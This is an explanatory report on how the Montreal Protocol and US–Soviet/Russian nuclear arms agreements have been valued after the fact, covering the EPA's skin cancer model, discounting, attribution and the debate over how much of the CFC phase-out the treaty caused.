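# What the Montreal Protocol and nuclear arms control were worth: retrospective cost-benefit assessments and their use for AI agreements

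## What it means to value a past treaty

A retrospective cost-benefit assessment of a treaty, which economists also call an ex post valuation, estimates the treaty's benefits and costs after the fact. Governments and researchers have made such estimates for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement under which countries gave up the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and for the agreements with which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their nuclear weapons. They have counted skin cancers avoided and money not spent on missiles, and have tried to estimate how much less likely a nuclear war became.

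Governments have begun to discuss international limits on artificial intelligence (AI), but there are few AI agreements from which to judge how much such limits could achieve. The estimates for older treaties in other fields are the obvious place to look. Any comparison can be no more reliable than those estimates, which depend heavily on assumptions that rarely appear beside the headline number.

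Treaties also seldom work by their original text alone. The Montreal Protocol at first committed its members to a schedule of reductions, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 covered more chemicals and required faster and deeper cuts. A valuation usually concerns the whole "regime", meaning the treaty together with the amendments, bodies, funds and inspections that carry it out.

### The agreements and their purposes

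Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Ozone-depleting substances, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and air conditioners, destroy that ozone. More ultraviolet radiation then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

The superpowers limited missiles and missile defences largely because each feared that the other might gain by striking first. Large, accurate missiles could destroy an opponent's missiles before launch, and a missile defence could then stop the few that survived, so a country with both would have reason to fire early in a crisis. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, calls the removal of such incentives "stability" and describes disarmament and advantage over the rival as two other aims that governments pursued.

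The table lists the main agreements. NPT stands for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. A strategic delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or bomber that carries nuclear warheads.

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Main limit | Status in late 2026 |
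|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | All UN member states | Phase-out of ozone-depleting substances | In force |
| NPT | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Nearly all states; not India, Israel or Pakistan | No nuclear weapons for any member except five recognised nuclear powers | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Expired 1977 |
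| ABM Treaty | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | US withdrew 2002 |
| SALT II | Signed 1979 | US, Soviet Union | 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles each, falling to 2,250 | Never in force; US dropped its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | Signed 1987, in force 1988 | US, Soviet Union | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrew 2019 |
| START I | Signed 1991, in force 1994 | US, Soviet Union; then Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads on each side | Expired 2009 |
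| START II | Signed 1993 | US, Russia | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each | Never in force |
| Moscow Treaty | Signed 2002, in force 2003 | US, Russia | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each | Ended 2011, when New START took effect |
| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | US, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed strategic delivery vehicles each | Expired 5 February 2026 |

*After New START* (2026) points out that the end of New START left the United States and Russia without binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s. Russia had suspended its implementation of the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for one more year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, but the treaty expired without an American answer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges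 ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). No replacement is in sight. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Most of the ozone regime's benefits, by contrast, have yet to arrive. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a paper from an environmental advocacy institute, places the ozone layer's recovery in 2066 and the full gains as late as 2100. Even a retrospective valuation of the Protocol is therefore largely a projection.

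### The formula

Whether the analyst counts cancers or missiles, the steps are much the same. She imagines the world without the treaty, compares the harm in that world with the harm in the real one, credits the treaty with some share of the difference, puts a value on that share, subtracts the costs, and converts each year's result into today's money. In one line:

V = Σ [ a × (H₀ − H₁) × v − C ] ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

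V is the net present value of the treaty, and Σ means adding up the results for every year t, counted in years from now. Within each year, H₀ is the harm without the treaty and H₁ is the harm with it. The attributed share, a, is the fraction of the difference that the treaty caused. v is the value of avoiding one unit of harm, C is the cost that the treaty caused, and r is the discount rate.

The **baseline (H₀)** is the assumed course of events without the agreement, which nobody can observe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) tells its analysts to use their best assessment of how the world would have developed, including changes in technology, prices and other policies, and to avoid outlier scenarios. Baselines used in practice can be cruder. Environment Canada's *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997* (1997), a global assessment for the treaty's tenth anniversary, measured costs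 against a world with no controls at all, in which use of ozone-depleting substances kept growing at its historical rate. The assumed growth rate matters a great deal because growth compounds. After 50 years, use would be 4.4 times as high at 3% a year, but only 1.6 times as high at 1%.

The same difficulty arises in budget studies of arms control, where H₀ is the money a government would have spent on weapons without the treaty. Rival estimates of what START saved are based on different plans for the forces the United States would otherwise have kept. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies to use several baselines when they are unsure which is right. That seems sensible for treaties too, since their baselines are usually more uncertain than those for domestic rules.

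For nuclear war, H is the expected harm, which is the probability of war in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. If a treaty cuts that probability from 1% to 0.8%, the relative risk reduction (the fraction by which the probability falls) is 20%. Both probabilities are invented for illustration, and real ones are very hard to obtain.

**Attribution (a).** Suppose CFC use fell a million tonnes below the baseline. Some of that fall might have happened without the treaty, because national governments were passing their own laws or companies had found cheaper substitutes. If the baseline already includes those developments, the entire difference is due to the treaty and a equals 1. If the baseline assumes no controls, a must be less than 1. An analyst can correct for these developments in either the baseline or a, but doing both would subtract the same tonnes twice.

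**The value of harm avoided (v).** Analysts usually value avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life, the total that people would pay for small risk reductions that together are expected to prevent one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $107 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10.7 million in total to prevent one death on average. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million, in 2022 dollars, as the central estimate.

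The value of a statistical life is less certain than its wide use might suggest. The 26 estimates behind it range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. They come from studies published between 1974 and 1991, most of them based on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and the EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated preferences. They also mostly concern deaths that follow soon after the risk, whereas a skin cancer may appear decades after the sunburn. The method suits nuclear war even less, because it prices slight changes in small individual risks, and a war could kill a large part of the population at once. *An Economic Framework For Coordinating Climate Policy With The Montreal Protocol*, a law-journal article, raises a similar doubt about cost-benefit analysis of any very large global problem that lasts for centuries.

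Leaving a harm unpriced does not avoid this problem, because the final sum then counts the benefit of preventing it as zero. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises the EPA for doing this in recent rules, where the agency counted the costs to industry but did not quantify the health benefits.

Analysts must also decide whose gains to count. A treaty that protects everyone will look far less valuable in a study that counts only the benefits to Americans. An arms agreement that gives one side an advantage may count as a benefit in a study of that side's interests and as a loss in a study of its rival's.

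**Costs (C)** are incremental, meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. Attribution applies here too, so if a company would have replaced its equipment anyway, the treaty did not cause that expense. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, publishes its spending, but Armstrong (1998), in *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol*, warns against confusing that spending with the real cost of the treaty. The Fund's accounts show what governments paid for particular projects and leave out what companies and consumers everywhere spent on the change.

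**The discount rate (r).** Discounting reduces future gains and costs so that an analyst can compare them with present ones. The discounting chapter of the same guidelines, EPA (2024), gives two reasons for it: people prefer to consume now, and money invested today yields more later. The chapter advises against raising the rate to account for doubt about whether a benefit will arrive, because readers could then not tell how much of the reduction came from delay and how much from doubt. In a retrospective study, some gains and costs are in the past, and the same arithmetic increases them. At 3%, a billion dollars spent 36 years ago counts as $2.9 billion today.

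### A worked example

If a treaty produces a single benefit of $100 billion 50 years from now, that benefit is worth about $23 billion today at a discount rate of 3% (100 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰). The same benefit is worth about $9 billion at 5% and about $3 billion at 7%.

All of these rates are respectable. American regulators long used 3% and 7% side by side, and in 2023 the White House budget office replaced both with a single rate of 2%, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At 2% the example is worth $37 billion, eleven times its value at 7%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office rescinded the new guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. A valuation of the Montreal Protocol under official American guidance could therefore have shrunk severalfold within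 two years without any new findings about ozone.

If the treaty caused only half of the benefit, the three values fall to about $11 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. At the 3% rate, halving the attributed share has the same effect as raising the discount rate to about 4.4%, and economists argue at length over smaller differences in the rate. The discount rate matters less for benefits that arrive sooner, so for those arriving within about 18 years, halving the share reduces the value more than raising the rate from 3% to 7% does.

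The attributed share and the discount rate matter even more once costs are counted. If the treaty cost $10 billion today, its net gain is $13 billion at a 3% discount rate with full attribution, but only a little over $1 billion with half attribution. At 5%, there is a net loss even with full attribution. Published valuations often show results at several discount rates. Readers should look just as hard for a range of attributed shares, and should treat a study without one as having assumed how much of the benefit the treaty caused.

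### Three kinds of estimate

Figures for a treaty's value come from at least three kinds of evidence, but people often quote them as though they all came from the same kind.

A forecast made before a treaty is signed helps a government decide whether to join. The forecaster has to guess what will happen without the treaty and what will happen with it, including how many countries will comply and how expensive the substitutes will be. Later events can correct the guess about what happens with the treaty, but never the guess about what would have happened without it. A forecast of the 1987 Protocol also could not account for the amendments that followed, so it valued a weaker regime than the one that eventually took effect.

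A statistical comparison sets members of a treaty against non-members, or the same countries before and after they joined. The EPA regards similar but unregulated cases as a possible source for a reasonable counterfactual, and comparing against them is the closest that treaty research can come to a controlled trial. The major treaties supply few such cases. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees*, the Montreal Protocol was the first UN treaty to achieve universal ratification, so there are no outsiders to compare, though researchers can still use the early years, when countries joined at different times. The NPT does have outsiders, but they stayed out partly to keep the option of a bomb, and many members might never have built one even without the treaty. This is a selection effect, in which states tend to join the agreements they would have obeyed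 anyway. The only parties to SALT and START were the superpowers and, for START I, three Soviet successor states, so such a comparison is hardly possible.

The remaining method is to model a world without the treaty, and it produces the most striking ozone figures. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) describes a study in *Nature* that simulated a century in which CFC use had continued and the extra ultraviolet radiation had stunted the plants that absorb carbon dioxide. Models like this can include physics and biology that comparisons of countries would miss, and they can reach decades into the future. They cannot establish that people would have gone on using the chemicals, because the modeller assumes this in the baseline. The EPA's figure of 443 million skin cancers avoided in the United States is an estimate of this kind.

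## Skin cancers and deaths avoided in the United States

The EPA's figure of 443 million skin cancers avoided comes from the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework (AHEF), a computer model that the agency developed in the 1990s and has revised several times. *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) describes the current version. The figure covers people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100, and the baseline is a world in which nobody ever restricted ozone-depleting substances. For the same people and baseline, the EPA estimates that 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts are avoided.

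The range of birth years follows from the model's assumptions. AHEF starts counting damage in 1980 and assumes that people live to 90, so the oldest people in it were born in 1890. The youngest are born in 2100, and the model follows them until they die, so the count runs almost to 2200.

### How the model works

AHEF is a series of calculations that starts with worldwide emissions of 16 substances in each year from 1950 to 2100. EPA ran it for three scenarios from the World Meteorological Organization's ozone assessments. In the first, there are no controls and emissions rise throughout the century. The second includes the Protocol as governments signed it in 1987, and the third adds its later amendments.

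Most of these substances stay in the air for decades, so the concentration in any year depends on what remains from earlier years as well as on new emissions:

Cₜ = e^(−1/τ) × Cₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−1/τ)) × τ × Eₜ

C is the concentration of one substance in year t, E is that year's emissions, and τ is the substance's lifetime in the atmosphere. EPA also applies a correction for short-lived substances. CFC-11, once common in plastic foams, has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 98% of it remains in the atmosphere after a year.

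The model allows three years for each gas to reach the stratosphere. It then converts all 16 into a common unit, called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC):

EESCₜ = Σ Cₜ₋₃ × f × (n_Cl + α × n_Br)

Here f is the fraction of the gas that breaks down and releases its chlorine or bromine, and the two n's are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, so α, the weight of a bromine atom relative to a chlorine atom, is 60 for most of the gases. A molecule of CFC-11 scores 1.4 (0.47 × 3), while a molecule of the fire suppressant halon 1301 scores 16.8 (0.28 × 60).

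A straight line links chlorine to the thickness of the ozone layer:

Ozoneₜ = Ozone₁₉₈₀ + (A ÷ B) × (EESCₜ − EESC₁₉₈₀)

A is the change in ozone that satellites measured between 1980 and 1990 at a given latitude and time of year. B is the rise in EESC over the same decade, 438 parts per trillion. In effect, EPA assumes that each further unit of chlorine will destroy as much ozone as each unit did in the 1980s. The agency considers this reasonable for middle latitudes, where ozone has changed relatively little. The model also keeps ozone from rising above its 1980 level or falling below 100 Dobson units, roughly a third of the normal thickness over the United States.

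Next, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) calculates how much ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground at each of 120 wavelengths, given the ozone overhead and the angle of the sun. Some wavelengths do much more harm than others, so AHEF weights each by how strongly it causes the disease in question. Researchers cannot ethically measure these effects by experimenting on people, so the weights for skin cancer come from tumours in hairless mice, corrected for human skin, and those for cataract come from laboratory tests on pig lenses. One peer reviewer of EPA's *Human Health Benefits of Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2006), an earlier account of AHEF, said the lack of suitable data for melanoma was one of the greatest sources of uncertainty.

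AHEF adds up the weighted radiation for every American county and every age up to 90, which gives each five-year birth cohort a lifetime dose. A dose-response factor then turns the dose into cases:

Cases in the scenario ÷ cases at 1980 ozone levels = 1 + BAF × relative change in lifetime dose

The biological amplification factor (BAF) is the percentage by which a disease increases when ultraviolet radiation increases by 1%. The skin cancer factors below come from the 2006 report, and EPA kept them in 2020. Keratinocyte cancers, chiefly basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, are common skin cancers that are rarely fatal, while melanoma is rarer and much more dangerous.

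| Health effect | BAF, men | BAF, women |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, cases and deaths | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Basal cell carcinoma, cases | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, cases | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Keratinocyte cancers, deaths | 0.71 | 0.46 |

A 10% higher lifetime dose would therefore cause 26% more squamous cell carcinomas and about 6% more melanomas in men. EPA estimated the melanoma factor by comparing death rates at 639 American locations with different amounts of sunlight, allowing for age and year of birth. AHEF calculates the extra cases in each scenario, and the number "avoided" is the difference between two scenarios.

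Parts of this chain can be checked. For the years around 2010, AHEF produces 70,000 melanomas and 8,200 melanoma deaths a year, compared with 63,000 and 8,800 in official American statistics. The radiation step also has some support. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) compared ground measurements from 17 sites between the Arctic and the South Pole with two other atmospheric models, run with and without the treaty. The measured trends from 1996 to 2018 were small or indistinguishable from zero, as the models predicted for a world with the treaty (*Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*). These checks give some confidence in the with-treaty scenario, but nearly all of the 443 million comes from the scenario without the treaty, which, like any baseline, cannot be observed.

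### What the amendments added

The original 1987 text would have prevented about half as many cases as the amended Protocol. In its summary of a 2021 paper by Madronich and colleagues, ACOM, the NCAR laboratory that helped build AHEF, estimates that the 1987 text would have prevented 223 million skin cancers, 1.0 million deaths and 30 million cataracts. EPA's table implies a slightly lower figure of 207 million skin cancers, because it attributes 236 million of the total to the amendments.

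The table also shows results counted only to 2100. EPA gives the totals for the amended Protocol and the amendments' share, and the last row is the totals minus that share.

| Compared with no controls | Skin cancers avoided | Skin cancer deaths avoided | Cataracts avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol, people born 1890–2100 | 443 million | 2.3 million | 63 million |
| 1987 text alone, people born 1890–2100 | 223 million | 1.0 million | 30 million |
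| Amended Protocol, cases up to 2100 | 104 million | 550,000 | 15 million |
| 1987 text alone, cases up to 2100 | 65 million | 340,000 | 10 million |

The amendments matter so much because the 1987 text would not have saved the ozone layer. It required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, but the remaining emissions would still have caused chlorine to build up. In the model, the original Protocol delays the collapse of the ozone layer by about 40 years. With the amendments, ozone over the middle latitudes returns to its 1980 level by about 2047, and people born from 2040 onwards have no extra skin cancer from ozone loss.

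The original Montreal Protocol, without its amendments, achieves more than 60% of the reduction in skin cancers up to 2100. The amendments account for most of the reduction only if the count continues into the next century, because the original text only delays the harm, and a delay matters much less over a longer period.

The 2006 report attributes about 97% of the amendments' benefit to the first one, the 1990 London amendment, which replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out. The 1992 Copenhagen amendment prevented about 6 million further skin cancers, and the 1997 adjustments about 1 million. These shares depend on the order in which governments adopted the rules. If they had skipped the London rules and gone straight to the stricter Copenhagen ones, Copenhagen would have received nearly all the credit. The 1987 text also arguably deserves more credit than its row in the table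 shows, because the later amendments built on it.

### Few of the cancers are fatal, and most come after 2100

About 0.5% of the 443 million cancers would have been fatal. Some 432 million are keratinocyte cancers, which doctors can usually cure. Melanoma accounts for only 11 million cases (2.5%) but 1.5 million of the 2.3 million deaths. The number of cancers alone therefore gives a misleading idea of how serious the avoided harm was, although treating 432 million keratinocyte cancers would still have been a heavy burden.

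Timing is a bigger problem for the headline figure of 443 million cancers. Only 104 million of them, less than a quarter, would have occurred by 2100. The other 339 million, and about three-quarters of the deaths, would have occurred in the 22nd century. *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* (Hosansky, 2021), NCAR's announcement of the results, gave the 443 million as cases prevented for people born "through the end of this century", which a hasty reader could take to mean cases prevented by then.

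Some delay is natural because skin cancer reflects a lifetime of exposure, but the large numbers come mainly from ozone loss in the scenario without controls. Summer ozone over the United States falls so fast after 2065 that it begins to reach the model's floor of 100 Dobson units around 2080. EPA calls the period after 2065 one of "catastrophic conditions", which it defines as the point beyond which it has "no confidence in our calculation results". Julia Lee-Taylor, one of the scientists behind the model, said in a press statement that ultraviolet radiation in this scenario has tripled by 2080, and that after that "our calculations for the health impacts start to break down" (CTV News, *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer has prevented millions*).

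The choice of dose-response formula can greatly change the estimated number of skin cancers when the increase in radiation is large. EPA describes its linear formula as suited to small changes, and also offers a power formula, in which cases are proportional to the dose raised to the power of the biological amplification factor (BAF). The two give almost the same result for a 1% change in radiation. For people who spend their whole lives under triple the radiation, squamous cell carcinoma would be 6 times as common as at 1980 ozone levels under the linear formula and 17 times as common under the power formula. The difference is small for melanoma in men, and the linear formula gives the higher estimate (2.2 times, compared with 1.9). Observations can't show which formula is right at such high radiation, because no population has lived under it.

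Spread over about 90 years, the 22nd-century figure of 339 million cancers comes to nearly 4 million a year in the United States alone. By comparison, the 2021 update of *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, from a UN scientific panel, cites an estimate of 6.7 million new skin cancers worldwide in 2019. The model may be right that a ruined ozone layer would do this much damage, but the estimate is for conditions far outside human experience.

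The estimates up to 2100, of 104 million skin cancers and 550,000 deaths avoided, are therefore better to quote. They are not very firm either, because they still include 35 years of catastrophic conditions.

AHEF is much more reliable for small departures from the treaty. After 2012, atmospheric measurements pointed to unexpected emissions of CFC-11, and EPA used the model to estimate the harm. If those emissions had stopped in 2020, they would have caused about 31,600 extra skin cancers and 170 deaths among Americans born by 2100. Some 90% of these cancers would occur before 2100, and the ozone layer would stay close to conditions that scientists have observed. The model is therefore probably more useful for estimating the value of catching a violation than the value of the whole treaty.

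### Behaviour, medicine and population

The scenario without controls assumes that governments and companies let emissions grow even as the ozone layer disappears. AHEF also assumes that Americans do not spend less time in the sun or use more protection, even when radiation has tripled.

EPA defends this by saying that changes in behaviour may cancel out if they occur both with and without the treaty. This is roughly true of a general trend such as better sunglasses, although a trend that made skin cancer rarer in both cases would still shrink the difference between them. But people would have much more reason to cover up without the treaty, so changes in behaviour that respond to the radiation itself would not cancel out.

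The effect could be very large. Suppose that radiation triples and people react by halving the share of it that reaches their skin. Their dose would then rise by 50% instead of 200%, which under AHEF's formula would eliminate three-quarters of the extra cancers. Many people would probably at least halve that share if they burned in a third of the usual time.

Unlike the 2020 model, EPA's *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1990 to 2010* (1999) allowed for such reactions. Its $530 billion estimate of the cumulative benefits of American ozone rules partly reflects people staying indoors or using more hats and sunscreen.

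If people would have avoided the sun more without the treaty, it prevented fewer cancers, but its value does not fall in proportion. Those people would have bought sunscreen and lost time outdoors, and a full valuation would count these losses as harm that the treaty prevented. The UN panel's 2021 update suggests that the Protocol let people continue to spend time outside safely, with benefits such as vitamin D production. Holding behaviour constant therefore overstates the cancers avoided and omits the losses from avoiding the sun. The second error partly offsets the first, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

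The ozone problem may also have changed people's behaviour in the real world. The panel's previous assessment, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* (2020), considers it likely that concern about ozone contributed to investment in sunscreen technology and to sun protection campaigns. If so, this concern helped Americans avoid some cancers that AHEF does not count.

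EPA's model also assumes no medical progress. It holds the underlying rate of disease in each age group at its 1995 to 2000 level and makes no allowance for people seeking treatment earlier. Applying these rates to patients in 2150 almost certainly overstates the deaths, unless progress against melanoma stops. The estimated number of cases could be too high or too low. EPA notes that rates of disease have risen since 2000, which would raise the estimate, while the UN panel's 2021 update reports signs of declining melanoma among younger people in some populations. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*, a later scientific review, lists the assumptions of unchanged behaviour, screening and mix of skin types among the main limitations of EPA's estimates.

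EPA tested its assumption about skin types. The model calculates skin cancer only for light-skinned people, and in the main results that category includes everyone who is neither solely white nor solely black in census data. Treating this group as dark-skinned reduces the number of skin cancers avoided from 443 million to 377 million, and deaths avoided from 2.3 million to 2.0 million. The true figures probably lie between these estimates. The range is modest compared with the effect of the end date, which changes the total fourfold, or of behaviour, which EPA did not vary in the same way.

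EPA describes its cataract estimates as an upper bound because the model's starting rates include all three forms of cataract, and only one has a clear link with ultraviolet exposure. EPA removed cataracts from the version of the model it described in 2006, because an analysis had found only a weak link with ultraviolet radiation in the United States. It put them back in 2010 with newer data.

### Other estimates

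Earlier versions of AHEF produce similar results where they are comparable. The 2006 results for the London, Copenhagen and 1997 changes add up to 245 million skin cancers and 1.3 million deaths avoided, compared with 236 million and 1.3 million for the amendments in the 2020 version. This agreement provides limited reassurance because the two versions share their dose-response factors and most of their structure, so they would also share any serious mistake. The 2015 update lowered projected disease slightly because it assumed lower emissions, and the 2020 update raised it significantly because the census projections showed a larger population.

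The 1999 study is harder to compare because it covered the ozone provisions of American clean air law over 175 years, while AHEF compares worldwide emissions with and without the Protocol.

Estimates from outside the EPA tend to be smaller, mostly because they cover fewer years. The UN Environment Programme's booklet *The Montreal Protocol and Human Health* (2015) projects that the treaty will have prevented at least 100 million skin cancers by the end of this century. AHEF's total for the same date is close, at 104 million, but the booklet discusses the whole world and AHEF covers only the United States, so the estimates are not really consistent. The booklet's figure is a minimum, which may explain part of the gap. *A One Health Perspective on Cancer*, a medical review, cites a projection of up to 2 million additional skin cancers by 2030 without the treaty. The worst ozone loss would have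 come after 2050, so a count that ends in 2030 leaves out nearly all the cases that make AHEF's total so large.

*Ozone Layer Depletion and Emerging Public Health Concerns* attributes to UNEP a rule of thumb that a 10% loss of ozone would add 300,000 keratinocyte cancers and 4,500 melanomas. By this estimate, too, moderate ozone loss is a serious health problem, but cases would reach the hundreds of millions only if the ozone layer collapsed and stayed that way for generations.

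No newer calculation has replaced EPA's. The UN panel quoted the agency's numbers in its 2020 update, and EPA's web page *Health and Environmental Effects of Ozone Layer Depletion*, last updated in March 2025, still gives the 443 million figure. The official publications that give this figure all repeat the output of one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

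## How much of the phase-out the treaty itself caused

In its estimates, EPA attributes to the Protocol all the cancers avoided relative to a world without controls (an attributed share of 1). But several countries had cut back on ozone-depleting chemicals years before the treaty.

In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. American consumers soon more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most of them, according to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also banned CFC aerosols. These bans mattered because the United States alone accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. They were also very cheap, since people could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. In 1980 EPA proposed freezing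 the other uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration, but American industry blocked the proposal.

### Did the early cuts need a treaty?

*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) makes the best-known statistical argument that the treaty changed little. The ozone layer is a public good, meaning that every country benefits from it, including those that do nothing to protect it. If countries act separately, each will ignore the gains to others and cut its emissions only until a further cut would cost it more than it would gain. Economists call the result a Nash equilibrium, in which no country can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Richer countries will usually pay for more protection, so cuts should rise with national income.

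Murdoch and Sandler compared countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s with their incomes, allowing for differences in how much each country wanted protection. They found a nearly linear relationship and concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting in their own interest. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch 1994), suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

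The result depends on poor data. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (Wagner 2009) showed that most of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that the figures overstated cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. These estimates also seem to have created a spurious link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the linear relationship disappeared.

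Murdoch and Sandler (2009) defended the older figures in their reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, as the information that policymakers had at the time. That might justify using them to study what governments believed about each other. But estimating how much of the phase-out the treaty caused requires the actual cuts, so Wagner's criticism seems decisive here.

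Even with good data, a pattern of cuts that fits self-interest would not show that countries would have made the same cuts without negotiations, because governments and companies may already have been preparing for international rules. The study also covers only the early cuts, before most of the phase-out. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had an effect.

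### What the United States could have achieved alone

Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from making the Protocol's cuts even if no other country had joined. His evidence is an EPA forecast from the time of the negotiations, which he takes from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The forecast's dollar amounts are in 1985 dollars.

| EPA forecast | No controls | US acts alone | Protocol |
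|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the US | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The United States would have gained about $65 in benefits for every dollar spent even if it had acted alone. This estimate uses EPA's figures, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. But even if EPA overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still exceed the costs.

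The share of the ozone benefit that would have come without a treaty depends heavily on how many years are counted. By 2050, American action alone prevents 5.3 of the 13.8 percentage points of ozone loss that the Protocol prevents, or 38%. By 2100, it prevents only 1 of 48.8 points, or 2%, because EPA expected growing CFC use elsewhere to overwhelm the American cuts.

The forecast overestimated the effect of the original 1987 treaty, which only delays the collapse of the ozone layer in EPA's later model. The last column is therefore closer to what the amended treaty achieved.

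Sunstein does not conclude that the treaty was unnecessary. European governments wanted only a freeze on CFCs, and developing countries wanted money before they would agree to cuts. American companies, especially the chemical maker DuPont, were also more eager to develop substitutes if they could sell them abroad. National self-interest can explain why the United States pushed for a treaty, but not why India or China would have given up cheap refrigerants.

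### Trade restrictions

Barrett's explanation is that the treaty made it expensive to stay out. His theoretical work had found that a voluntary environmental agreement attracts many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating, because countries benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not they join. The Protocol overcame this problem by restricting members' trade with non-members in ozone-depleting substances and in products that contained them. It also threatened a ban on goods made using those substances.

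Suppose, for example, that complying would cost a country $5 million a year and that its own cuts would bring it $1 million in benefits. Without trade restrictions, it would lose $4 million by joining, so it stays out. Now suppose that losing all its trade in the restricted goods would cost it $10 million, and that its actual loss is proportional to the members' share of world trade. If members account for 20% of trade, staying out costs $2 million and the country still refuses to join. If they account for 60%, staying out costs $6 million and it joins. The tipping point is 40%, where staying out costs the same $4 million as joining. Each new member makes it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out.

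The restrictions also discouraged CFC makers from moving to countries outside the treaty. DuPont had warned about such moves, which could have cancelled much of what the members achieved.

Every UN state eventually joined, which fits Barrett's account but does not prove it. Developing countries also received money from the Multilateral Fund and extra time to comply, and either could have persuaded them to join. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) studied countries' decisions on whether to ratify and rejected free riding as an explanation. We would expect that result whether trade restrictions worked or most countries simply wanted to protect the ozone layer.

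### Did companies already have substitutes?

If companies had good substitutes for CFCs by 1987, they might soon have switched without a treaty. Sunstein leans towards this view and attributes the American industry's change of position in 1986 to progress with safe alternatives. Dugoua (2023) challenges this view in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, a study of patents and scientific articles.

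Dugoua identified 14 chemicals that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Chemists had known most of these molecules for decades, but companies still had to find cheap ways to make them, test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to them. Manufacturers had abandoned this research around 1981, after estimating that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

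She then counted the American patents and the scientific articles that mentioned each chemical. Both rose sharply after 1987, but chemical research might have grown anyway, so she needed a comparison group. She chose hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From these she selected the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Her estimate is a difference between two changes:

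Effect = (change for CFC substitutes after 1987) − (change for comparison chemicals after 1987)

Dugoua found about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The increase for articles was over 500%.

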